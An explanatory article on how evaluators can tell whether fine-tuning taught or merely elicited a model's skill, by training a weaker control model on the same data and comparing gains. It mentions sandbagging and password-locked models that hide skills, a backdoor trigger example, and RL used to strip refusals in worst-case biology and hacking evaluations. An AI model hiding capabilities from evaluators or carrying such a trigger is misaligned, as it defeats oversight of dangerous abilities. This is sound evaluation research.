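# Training weaker models on the same data to tell taught gains from elicited ones

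## What a gain from fine-tuning can mean

Training a weaker model on the same data is a way to find out why fine-tuning improved a stronger one. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a narrow task. If the model scores higher afterwards, the training data may have taught it the skill, or it may already have had the skill and the training brought it out. If a weaker model without the skill gains about as much from the same data, the data probably taught the skill. If it gains far less, the stronger model probably improved because of something it already had. The comparison is most useful in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, because evaluators fine-tune models to learn what malicious users could do with them.

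### Pretraining, fine-tuning and elicitation

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that start at random values. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights over an enormous collection of text until the model predicts each next fragment well. In the process, it learns grammar, facts, some programming and much that nobody set out to teach. Fine-tuning continues training these weights on a much smaller, more specific dataset.

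In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), that dataset consists of demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, and training raises the probability that the model gives those answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, reject the common description of SFT as imitation and RL as discovery. The choice of method does not settle what happened to the model, since demonstrations can contain skills it never had and rewards may only make an existing behaviour common.

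Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many practitioners use low-rank adapters (LoRA). The original weights stay fixed, and training changes only small matrices added alongside them. This limits how much information training can add to the model. *Bits That Count* found experimentally that such capacity limits predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning.

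Evaluators fine-tune models because a plain question often doesn't draw out everything a model can do. For instance, some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, which *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites as a case where prompting failed to show a model's skill. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and it can also involve better prompts, access to tools or picking the best of several answers. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

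METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gives three reasons to enhance a model before testing it. Someone who steals or downloads the weights can fine-tune them. Users of a widely deployed model will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to put a limit on what they will find. An outside evaluator may also worry that the developer has tweaked the model to fail the test's tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. In its guidelines, METR therefore asks for at least basic fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Code of Practice also requires its signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and lists fine-tuning among the examples, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). *The Elicitation Game* provides some experimental support for fine-tuning, which was the only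 method that recovered a skill researchers had deliberately hidden in a model on a code-generation task.

OpenAI did this on a large scale before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used RL to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and trained it further on biology questions, web browsing and hacking exercises. Demonstrations or rewards used for this purpose are called elicitation data, although calling them that assumes they draw out abilities the model already has rather than teach it new ones.

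### The attribution problem

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator gives a model laboratory protocols, each with one planted error, and the model finds the error in 10% of them. The evaluator then fine-tunes the model on 500 demonstrations, each a protocol with its error and an explanation. When tested on protocols it has not seen, the model finds the error in 60%. It may have had the necessary biology knowledge from the start but answered in the wrong format, refused, or summarised the protocol instead of checking the steps. Or it may have had little of that knowledge, and the demonstrations taught it which steps tend to go wrong. It may also have learned how the people who wrote the dataset tend to plant errors, which is not the skill the evaluator cares about.

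The 10% does not help to choose between these accounts. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability (one that the model has but does not show under ordinary prompting) and an absent one can start from the same score. In the gpt-oss tests, for example, the released model refused to answer a set of free-response biology questions, so it scored zero, as a model without the knowledge could. After fine-tuning, it passed the human expert baseline.

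Reading the model's failed answers can help narrow the possible explanations for a gain. METR's guidelines separate "spurious" failures, such as refusals and formatting mistakes, from "real" ones, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. A small amount of training should remove spurious failures on almost any set of tasks, but it is unclear whether further effort will fix real ones. However, METR calls its recommendations informed guesses and had not checked by experiment that failures fall into these groups. And if fine-tuning does remove a reasoning failure, the evaluator still has to ask whether the demonstrations supplied the missing idea.

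### What counts as already having a skill

Greenblatt and colleagues know of no rigorous account of model capabilities, so they offer an informal one. A model exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In their example, translating single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French-English dictionary, since a model with no French could look the words up.

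Training data can supply the vocabulary for a translation test, as a dictionary would. If 500 training pairs include the words on the test, a model can score well by memorising them. If the test words are all new and the model translates them anyway, it must have learned them in pretraining, except for words that look alike in both languages. Few skills divide into separate items as cleanly as vocabulary does. Five hundred worked examples of protocol debugging contain general lessons that carry over to new protocols, so a test on unseen items does not by itself show whether fine-tuning taught the skill or elicited it.

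This account is of limited use here for two reasons. It is hard to show that a model does not possess a skill, because a better prompt may exist that nobody has found. Greenblatt and colleagues also deliberately leave out skills that a little fine-tuning would bring out but no prompt would, and someone with access to the weights could exploit those skills.

Li and Liu define the boundary by what the model could already reach. Write p₀(y|x) for the probability that the pretrained model gives response y to prompt x, and q(y|x) for the probability after fine-tuning. They describe fine-tuning as the search for the q that makes this quantity, which they call the free energy by analogy with physics, as small as possible:

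F(q) = E_q[E(x, y)] + β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

The first term is the average "energy" of the model's responses, which is low for responses that the demonstrations or rewards favour. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p₀, and β sets the price of moving. The solution is

q*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(−E(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. So each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its energy, and then rescaled. In RL the energy is simply the reward with its sign reversed.

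Suppose, for example, that the pretrained model answers a question correctly once in 1,000 attempts, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.1. Fine-tuning then multiplies the correct answer's odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, which raises its probability from 0.1% to about 96%. This would look like a new ability on a benchmark, even though the pretrained model could already produce the answer and anyone who sampled it a few thousand times would have seen it.

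However, this kind of reweighting multiplies the pretrained model's probabilities, so it cannot produce a response whose probability was zero. In SFT, the energy term grows without limit when the demonstrations contain responses to which the pretrained model gave almost no probability. Because language models assign some minute probability to nearly every string of text, Li and Liu replace the strict zero with "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Elicitation changes the probabilities of behaviours inside that set, while creation changes which behaviours the set contains. A rare success that turns up under repeated sampling counts as elicitation. A gain is closer to creation when the solution depends on a long run of improbable intermediate steps, because the model may need search, tools or new information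 to reach it.

The boundary depends on the budget, as Li and Liu acknowledge, and they propose no unique way to measure it. Repeated sampling is also a poor guide on some tests. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random will pick the right answer at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time, so a success of this kind is not evidence of skill. Still, the two accounts together give two usable terms. The elicited gain is the part of an improvement that comes from skill the model had before fine-tuning and that a reasonable prompt or a feasible amount of sampling might have revealed. The taught gain is the part that comes from skill or knowledge supplied by the fine-tuning data.

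A real improvement can include both taught and elicited gains. Wallace and colleagues attribute the rise in gpt-oss's biology scores partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater biological ability.

### Why an evaluator needs to know

If the gain in the protocol example was mostly elicited, the 60% score mainly reflects an ability the model had before fine-tuning, and other people could probably elicit it with other data. If the gain was mostly taught, the score reflects the dataset at least as much as the model, and a different model might have reached a similar score with the same 500 demonstrations.

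Elicited and taught gains call for different estimates of who could do harm. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent capability with little data and computing power, while the need to teach a capability presents a higher and more predictable barrier. *Bits That Count* supports this with experiments in which elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information from the training data than teaching to reach comparable performance, and sometimes needed only a single example. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training between 10 and 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

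A taught gain can still be dangerous, because an attacker can repeat the fine-tuning if the dataset is public or easy to assemble. But the danger then depends on access to the data as well as to the model, and that access varies. Wallace and colleagues say that building some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

### The four measurements

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* comes close to suggesting a control. It notes that training a model directly on a task such as "behave badly when the prompt contains the year 2024" may simply teach it the task, which probably even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could learn. The claim about GPT-2 is a guess, but anyone with the training data could test it. If GPT-2 did learn the task, a modern model's success after the same training would be weak evidence that it already had the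 skill.

The method needs four scores on the same test. The target model, whose gain is in question, takes the test before and after fine-tuning. So does the control model, a weaker model that receives the same training data. The gap is the target's gain minus the control's gain. Two invented outcomes for the protocol example show the contrast:

| | Before | After | Gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
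| Target model | 10% | 60% | 50 points | |
| Control model, first outcome | 5% | 52% | 47 points | 3 points |
| Control model, second outcome | 5% | 12% | 7 points | 43 points |

If a weaker model trained on the same demonstrations performs about as well as the target model, this suggests that the demonstrations could have taught nearly all of the skill. If it performs much worse, this suggests that the target relied on something the weaker model lacked, though not necessarily the skill itself.

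Published evaluations often include only some of these scores. Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three rival open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but did not fine-tune the rivals. They wanted to know whether the release would add to what attackers could already download. The comparison is informative for that purpose, though somewhat unfair to gpt-oss because, as they note, it underestimates the rivals' worst case. Without the rivals' scores after the same training, it cannot show how much of gpt-oss's gain came from the data.

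The control can be one of five kinds. A random-initialisation control has the same architecture as the target but starts from random weights, so it has no pretraining. A smaller model has been pretrained but has fewer weights and usually less skill. A model of an older generation may match the target in size but was trained on earlier data with earlier methods. The two controls most similar to the target are an earlier checkpoint, which is a copy of the target's weights saved partway through training, and a capability-removed twin, which developers train the same way but without the data for the skill in question.

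## The argument from the gap between two models

Write S₀ and S₁ for the target model's scores before and after fine-tuning, and C₀ and C₁ for the control model's. The simplest reading of the four scores treats the control's gain as what the data teaches, and anything the target gained beyond that as elicited:

taught gain = C₁ − C₀

elicited gain = (S₁ − S₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

For the protocol example's two invented outcomes, this gives a taught gain of 47 points and an elicited gain of 3 in the first, and 7 and 43 in the second. But the control is a different model, so subtracting its gain makes sense only if it matches the gain the target would have made from the data in a situation that never occurred.

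### The gain nobody can observe

The evaluator wants to know how much the target would have gained from the data if it had lacked the latent skill but had otherwise been the same. This is the taught gain, T. The elicited gain is the rest, (S₁ − S₀) − T. If the target would have risen only from 10% to 40% without its latent skill, T is 30 points and the elicited gain is 20.

Nobody can measure T directly. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls the general reason the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The effect of a treatment on a person or object is the difference between the outcome with the treatment and the outcome without it, and no one can observe both. A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme can't also spend that year on the standard one.

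Part of this problem goes away with language models, because an evaluator can copy the weights, fine-tune only one copy and observe the effect on the target. But every copy of the target has the latent skill. To observe T, someone would have to remove that skill from the weights without changing anything else, including the model's ability to learn the skill again. Holland also counts something as a cause only if it could have been different for the unit in question, so a student's schooling can be a cause of a test score but the student's gender can't. For an outside evaluator with a finished model, a latent skill looks more like a fixed attribute. A developer who can run pretraining twice can treat the skill as something to include or leave out. This is the idea behind the capability-removed twin, though the twin is still a second model.

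Economists fill a similar gap in their evidence with a comparison group, using a method called difference-in-differences. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with American states that expanded Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Economists take the change in insurance coverage in those states and subtract the change in states that did not expand it. This gives the average effect of the expansion if coverage in both groups would have changed by the same amount without it, an assumption known as parallel trends. The groups may start at different levels of coverage.

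The formula for the gap is the same, but the roles are easy to confuse. Both models receive the fine-tuning, whereas the comparison states in the Medicaid study receive no treatment. Fine-tuning therefore corresponds to the passage of time, and the Medicaid expansion corresponds to the latent skill, which only the target is supposed to have. Parallel trends then means that C₁ − C₀ equals T.

Roth and colleagues also list an assumption that often goes unstated, which is that the treatment has no effect before it begins. For models, this means the latent skill must not already raise S₀. If the target shows half of its skill before fine-tuning, S₀ already includes that half, so the gap leaves it out.

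### The four premises

The simple reading is correct if four things are true:

1. Both models received the same training.
2. The control does not have the skill latently.
3. The control can learn from the data as well as the target would have if the target had lacked the skill.
4. Gains that begin at different scores are comparable.

Giving two models the same training requires more than using the same dataset. Donoway and colleagues show that the amount of generalisable information a model learns from a dataset depends on the training algorithm, including settings such as the learning rate, and they advise holding the algorithm fixed in comparisons. In reinforcement learning, each model also trains on its own answers, so the two models can train on different material even when the tasks and rewards are identical.

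Evaluators can't easily be sure that a pretrained control lacks the skill. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) argues that pretraining data is so broad that a pretrained model is unlikely to lack every capability relevant to a later task. A low C₀ doesn't prove that the control lacks the skill, just as the target's low first score didn't prove that the target lacked it. Whether a dataset teaches or elicits a skill also depends on the model, so an evaluator can't assume that a dataset that taught the skill to one model would teach it to another. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in advance turned a later teaching task into an elicitation task, and cut the amount of information involved by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

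The premise about learning compares the control with an imaginary version of the target that lacks the skill in question. A control that learns more slowly than the real target can still be a good one, since the target may learn quickly because it has that skill. The control is misleading if it also lacks something the imaginary version would have kept, such as the vocabulary needed to follow the demonstrations.

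T therefore depends on how the evaluator defines the skill. If the skill is finding errors in protocols, the imaginary target keeps its knowledge of biology and may learn a lot from 500 examples, which would make T large. If the evaluator counts the biology as part of the skill, the imaginary target lacks that knowledge, and T is probably smaller. Two evaluators could agree on all four scores and still disagree about how much was elicited, because they removed different things from the imaginary target.

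A rise from 5% to 15% and a rise from 85% to 95% are both 10 points, but they may not reflect equal amounts of learning. The gap between two models' gains can therefore depend on the scale used to measure them. Chance differences between training runs can also produce a gap.

The four scores cannot confirm these premises. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) makes the equivalent point about the parallel trends assumption, which is untestable because nobody observes what the treated group would have done without the treatment. Economists often check whether the groups moved in parallel before the treatment. An evaluator could similarly fine-tune both models on material that neither could already know, such as the rules of a newly invented code, and check whether they gain equally.

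Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often lack the statistical power to detect a difference, and that going ahead only when the check passes can distort the results. One alternative they describe is to assume that the groups diverge no more after treatment than they did before it. Suppose the two models' gains on the invented tasks never differ by more than 5 points. If the same limit applies to protocol debugging, a gap of 43 points means an elicited gain of between 38 and 48. The limit is still an assumption, but it is explicit, so others can dispute it.

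### Which way the errors run

Suppose that the other premises hold but the control has some latent skill, learns less well than it should, or both. Let h be the points it gains from its own latent skill and m the points it misses because it could not learn them. Then

C₁ − C₀ = T + h − m

The simple reading counts this whole sum as the taught gain. So h makes the taught gain look too large and the elicited gain too small, while m does the reverse. In the table's hypothetical example, the target gains 50 points and T is 30, so the correct elicited gain is 20.

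| Control model | Its gain | Taught gain, simple reading | Elicited gain, simple reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all four premises | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Has latent skill worth 15 points | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| Misses 15 points it should have learned | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| Has both faults | 30 | 30 | 20 |

A control with both faults gives the right answer in this example only because the errors happen to cancel out. A control that learns better than the imaginary target would have, perhaps because the training settings suit it, makes the taught gain look too large, as does a control with latent skill.

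Adding more control models has limited value. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) shows that the error in a difference-in-differences estimate is the treated group's unseen trend minus the comparison group's trend. Subtracting the estimates from two comparison groups cancels the treated group's trend. Similarly, comparing two control models can show how much they differ from each other but not how far either is from T. For example, five small models may agree closely because they all lack the same vocabulary.

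Controls are more useful when the evaluator has reason to believe that their errors run in a particular direction. A randomly initialised control certainly lacks the latent skill but may learn poorly, so the true elicited gain is at most as large as the gap. A late checkpoint of the target may have part of the skill but probably learns about as well as the target. If it does, the true elicited gain is at least as large as the gap. With a gap of 40 points from the first control and 8 from the second, the evaluator could place the elicited gain between 8 and 40 points. Roth and colleagues mention a similar approach in economics, which uses comparison groups known to be more or less affected by an outside influence than the treated group.

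### Five possible outcomes

An experiment with one target and one control has five main possible outcomes. These outcomes can overlap, since a control that starts below the target and ends level with it has also gained more than the target.

| Outcome | Simple reading | Rival readings |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target gains | The gain was elicited | The target learned something new from data that the control could not follow, or the training settings suited only the target |
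| Both gain equally | The gain was taught | Both had the skill latently, or both learned a shortcut that works on this test |
| The control gains more | None, because the elicited gain comes out negative | The target already showed the skill, the control had more latent skill, or the training damaged the target |
| Both reach the same final score | The data brings either model to this level | Both reached the limit of the test, or each arrived there for a different reason |
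| Neither gains | The data neither taught nor elicited anything | The data or training was poor, the test was too hard to register progress, or the skill needs other methods to bring it out |

When only the target gains, and both models were trained equally, the gap shows that the demonstrations were not sufficient for a model like the control. It does not show that the target already had the skill. A target that knows biology but has never debugged a protocol might learn debugging from the 500 demonstrations, while a control without the biology learns nothing from them. The gap would then be as large as if the target had been an expert debugger before training.

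Equal gains suggest that the data taught both models something, but it may not have been the intended skill. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* describes "weakly relevant" capabilities, such as recognising an incidental feature that reveals the answer in the fine-tuning data but not elsewhere. If the people who planted the errors always changed a temperature, both models could learn to look for odd temperatures. Testing the models on protocols with errors planted by other people would expose this.

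Controls have gained more than targets on a large scale, although such a result can look like a mistake in the experiment. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. With equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models gained far more, often starting from chance level, and the difference between the two groups disappeared.

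If the newer models are the targets and the older ones are the controls, the simple formula gives a negative elicited gain, but an amount of skill can't be negative. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models had more practice at the test tasks before the fine-tuning. That practice had already raised their initial scores, so it was not latent, and fine-tuning had less to add.

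The training settings could also have favoured the older models, because several newer models lost accuracy after fine-tuning at the standard learning rate, and the researchers had to use a tenth of it. To check this, they gave each newer model the best of several learning rates on MMLU and left the older models with their original ones. The estimated difference between the groups only moved from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones.

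Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' reading of the equal final scores also depends on the assumption that practice at a test task saturates, meaning that past a certain amount, more of it makes no difference. Otherwise, models that had practised before would still be ahead after all the models trained on the same data. The researchers cite the fact that the older models caught up as some evidence for saturation, but this is a little circular, since they assume saturation to explain why those models caught up. A separate experiment gives better support. They fine-tuned copies of the older models to give them an advantage much like that of the newer ones, and further fine-tuning of both the copies and the originals removed it. An evaluator with one target and one control has no such evidence, so if both finish at 60%, their scores might still differ under harder protocols.

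If neither model gains, the data may contain nothing to learn. In one of Donoway and colleagues' toy models, the training labels are random, and performance on new examples does not improve however much the model trains. But the target may still have the skill, and another dataset or a better prompt might bring it out.

### When data and prior skill work only together

Even if an evaluator somehow knew T, it might be a mistake to divide the gain into a taught part and an elicited part. Suppose that the protocols are written in a shorthand that only the fine-tuning data explains, and that finding the errors takes biology that only pretraining supplied. A model needs both to score anything at all:

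| | Without the fine-tuning data | With the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Without the biology | 0% | 0% |
| With the biology | 0% | 60% |

The table doesn't show how to divide the 60-point gain between the biology and the data, because neither helped without the other. On the simple reading, the biology gets credit for all 60 points, but the same reasoning would give the data all 60 too, for a total of 120. Giving each 30 would add up correctly, but the table doesn't support that split over any other.

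Geneticists have had this argument about genes and environment. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, objected to attempts to measure how much each contributes to a trait. Lewontin writes that if two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. When causes interact, we can't divide their effect in an individual case into separate amounts due to each.

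Researchers often try to avoid this difficulty by studying variation in a population. The analysis of variance divides differences between individuals into portions associated with genes, environment and their interaction. Lewontin replies that the size of each portion depends on which genes and environments are common in that population. The same is true of the protocol example. Suppose half the models in a collection are fine-tuned, and the models have the scores in the table above. If 90% of the models have the biological knowledge, the data accounts for about 82% of the variance in scores and the knowledge for 9%. If only 10% have it, the data accounts for about 5% and the knowledge for 47%. Interaction accounts for the rest. These shares change only because the mix of models changes, since the data and the knowledge combine in the same way in both cases.

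Lewontin allows one exception, when the effects of the two causes add up, so that each makes the same difference whatever the state of the other. A latent skill that contributes to the gain can't meet this condition, because by definition it adds nothing to the score before fine-tuning, so any difference it makes afterwards depends on the fine-tuning. In the regression that Roth and colleagues give for difference-in-differences, the estimate is the coefficient on an interaction term. The gap has the same form, since it measures how much more the data raises the target's score than the control's. Calling that amount the elicited gain is a convention that assigns the whole interaction to the prior skill.

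*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tries to separate the sources of a gain one question at a time. It studies strong models trained on answers from weaker ones, and sorts questions by whether the weak supervisor gets them right and whether a strong model trained on correct answers does. When the supervisor is wrong but both the student and the model trained on correct answers are right, the paper attributes the student's knowledge to elicitation. On other questions, the student's success could come from elicitation, the supervisor's knowledge or the fine-tuning data. Sorting can identify questions where only one explanation is available, but it can't divide the credit for an answer that needed both the shorthand and the biology.

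The objection rules out a general division of the 60 points, but an evaluator can still use the comparison to answer the narrower question of whether this data would have brought a model without the skill to the same score. In the shorthand example, it would not have. The target would not have reached 60% without the data either. Both statements can be true because neither assigns a share of the points. Holland makes the underlying point that the effect of a cause is always relative to some alternative. If the premises hold, the gap estimates the effect of having the skill rather than lacking it, for a model trained on this data.

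Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, makes a similar distinction in biology. He reports wide agreement that it makes no sense to credit genes or environment in a single case, but holds that one of them may still be responsible for more of the variation across a population. He considers the analysis of variance a poor tool for measuring even that, and proposes a replacement.

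Even the narrower answer does not show what the target's advantage consists of. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's own examples for blurring effects with measurable factors, which hides how hard it is to trace a difference in traits to particular genes or conditions. A 43-point gap is an effect in this sense. The factor behind it could be knowledge of biology, practice at finding mistakes or better reading of long documents, and the evaluator needs other experiments to find out which.

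## How to measure the gap

The size of a gap depends on the scale used to measure skill, and a gap on one scale can disappear on another. Suppose fine-tuning raises the target's accuracy from 40% to 80% and the control's from 10% to 40%. The target gained 40 percentage points and the control 30, so the gap is 10 points. An evaluator could also compare odds, which are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. The target's odds rose from 0.67 (40 to 60) to 4 (80 to 20), and the control's from 0.11 (10 to 90) to 0.67 (40 to 60). Both grew by a factor of six, so there is no gap when gains are measured as ratios of odds.

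Other reasonable scales give different answers again:

| Scale | Target | Control | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +40 | +30 | Target |
| Odds | ×6 | ×6 | Neither |
| Final score divided by first score | ×2 | ×4 | Control |
| Share of errors removed | two thirds | one third | Target |

Economists face the same problem when they use difference-in-differences. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) notes that when two groups start at different levels, comparing absolute changes can give a different answer from comparing percentage changes, in sign as well as size.

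An evaluator uses the control's gain to predict how far the target would have risen without its latent skill. Measured in points, the prediction is 40% plus 30, or 70%, which leaves 10 points of elicited gain. Measured in odds, the prediction is 80%, which leaves none. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) shows that the difference between two such predictions is the error from using the wrong scale. If the target would have gained as many points as the control without its latent skill, an evaluator who uses odds misses 10 points of elicited gain. If its odds would instead have grown by the same factor as the control's, an evaluator who uses points reports 10 points of elicited gain that don't exist.

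### Ceilings, floors and guessing

No model can score above 100%, which limits how much a strong target can gain. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) gives an example in which the comparison group rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the treated group starts at 0.7. If the trends were parallel, the treated group would reach 1.3, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1. If these were the scores of a control and a target model, the target could gain at most 30 points against the control's 60, so the gap couldn't be better than −30, however much latent skill the target has. Using odds keeps the prediction below 100%. The control's odds rise by a factor of 16, and multiplying the target's odds by 16 gives about 97%. But that leaves only 3 points in which an elicited gain could appear, so a harder test would help more than a new scale.

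Odds cause trouble at scores of zero instead. The odds there are also zero, so the ratio of new odds to old is infinite. A target that starts by refusing every question, as gpt-oss did on one of the biology tests, would show an infinite gain after any improvement.

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing gets about 25%. The usual correction subtracts 25 points from the score and divides the result by 0.75. This gives the share of questions the model knew, if it guessed at random on the rest. Suppose the control rises from 28% to 40% and the target from 40% to 55%. The target gained more in points (15 against 12) and slightly more in odds (a factor of 1.8 against 1.7). After the correction, the control rises from 4% to 20% and the target from 20% to 40%. The target still gains more in points (20 against 16), but the control gains more in odds (a factor of 6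 against 2.7).

### When the choice of scale stops mattering

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when economists can ignore this problem. Parallel trends holds on every scale that preserves the order of outcomes only if the whole distribution of untreated outcomes, not just the average, moves in parallel. For every value y, the share of untreated outcomes at or below y must change by the same amount in both groups.

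This can happen in essentially three situations. First, treatment may be as good as random, so that the two groups would have had the same outcomes without it. For models, this means a control that matches the target in everything except the latent skill, and a capability-removed twin comes closest. Second, untreated outcomes may not change over time, which for fine-tuning means that a model without the skill learns nothing from the data. Third, the first case may hold for part of the population and the second for the rest. In Roth and Sant'Anna's example, younger workers' earnings change over time but are alike in both groups, while older workers' earnings differ between the groups but never change. A test would fit this pattern if the data had the same effect on both models for some questions and no effect on the others.

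A smaller or older control probably fits none of these descriptions. The result also doesn't guarantee that parallel trends in average scores will hold for odds, even when each answer is simply right or wrong. Roth and Sant'Anna point out that, for such outcomes, parallel trends on one scale implies parallel trends on all of them. But they rescale individual outcomes, which only replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, whereas the evaluator computes odds from the average score.

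If graders mark each answer from 0 to 10, an evaluator can check one consequence of the condition. Suppose 50% of the control's answers get a 0 before training and none do afterwards, while 30% of the target's answers get a 0 before training. Under the condition, a target without the latent skill would then get a 0 on −20% of its answers after training, which is impossible, so the gap must depend on the scale. Roth and Sant'Anna ran this kind of check on American minimum-wage increases between 2007 and 2015, and it implied a negative number of workers earning about $5 to $7 an hour. They caution that passing the check does not prove the scale is harmless.

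Otherwise, the evaluator needs a reason to prefer one scale, which a theory of the training process may provide. In Li and Liu's formula for fine-tuning with rewards, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a factor that depends only on the reward and the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If two models are trained with the same settings, their odds on each question should therefore be multiplied by the same factor, wherever they started. This gives limited support for using odds, because average scores over questions of varying difficulty need not follow the same rule.

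Choosing a control that starts at the same score as the target is simpler. If both start at 10% and the target finishes higher, it has gained more on every scale. However, if an evaluator tries many models and picks one that matches, the match may be luck. That model's score will probably drift back towards its usual level on the next test, even without training. *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) finds that converting scores to a scale such as log-odds does not remove the bias from this kind of drift. Measuring the starting scores again on new questions would help.

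### Gains or final scores

Suppose the target goes from 50% to 70% and the control from 10% to 60%. The control gained 30 points more, but the target finished 10 points ahead. The final scores show that the data brings a weaker model to nearly the same level, which matters to someone worried about the dataset. But they also include the 50% the target could already do before training. Comparing gains leaves out that earlier skill, though the result then depends on the scoring scale.

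The two comparisons can also disagree because of refusals. If the target refuses everything at first and goes from 0% to 55%, while a more compliant control goes from 20% to 55%, their final scores are equal but the target gains 20 points more. A larger share of the target's improvement may come from dropping its refusals.

In two of Roth and Sant'Anna's situations, a single difference is enough. If the control matches the target in everything but the latent skill, the difference in final scores measures the effect of that skill. If the data teaches nothing to a model without the skill, the target's own gain measures the effect, and the evaluator needs no control. Economists can also adjust for the starting score statistically instead of subtracting it. *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* (2019) compares this approach with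 difference-in-differences. Doing this for language models would require a regression across many models. With one target and one control, publishing the starting and final scores of both at least lets readers make either comparison.

### Information absorbed in bits

Scores show where training began and ended, but not how much a model had to take from the data along the way. Donoway and colleagues measure this in bits. Imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, using the model's predictions to compress them. An answer to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a likely answer is cheap and a surprising one is expensive. After each answer, both copies train on it in the same way, and Alice sends the next one using the updated model. The total cost is the prequential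 code length (the word is short for "predictive sequential"):

code length = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where pᵢ₋₁ is the prediction of the model after it has trained on the first i − 1 examples. Some of this cost would remain even with the finished model, because it still can't predict every answer with certainty. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts that remainder:

EDL = code length − n × (average bits per new example after training)

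Here n is the number of training examples. Training can continue for several passes over the data, but the code length counts only the model's first exposure to each example.

In a toy version of the protocol task, each protocol has 16 steps and the model must name the faulty one. Before training, both models spread their probability evenly over the steps.

| Example | Target's probability for the right step | Bits | Control's probability for the right step | Bits |
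|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 4 | 1/16 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Code length | | 8 | | 16 |

Suppose that after several more passes over the five examples, both models need an average of 1 bit for each new protocol. Subtracting 5 bits leaves an EDL of 3 for the target and 11 for the control. If the two models' test scores also match each other both before and after training, the gap in scores is zero on every scale, yet the control absorbed almost four times as much information. The equal scores suggest that the data is enough to teach a model like the control. The target's low EDL suggests that it did not need most of that teaching, which a comparison of scores alone would not show.

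The target's whole EDL comes from the first example. Donoway and colleagues explain how this could happen with a learner choosing between several possible rules. If only one rule fits the first example, that example is enough to identify it. Similarly, a pretrained model with a latent skill may only need to identify which of its existing abilities the task requires.

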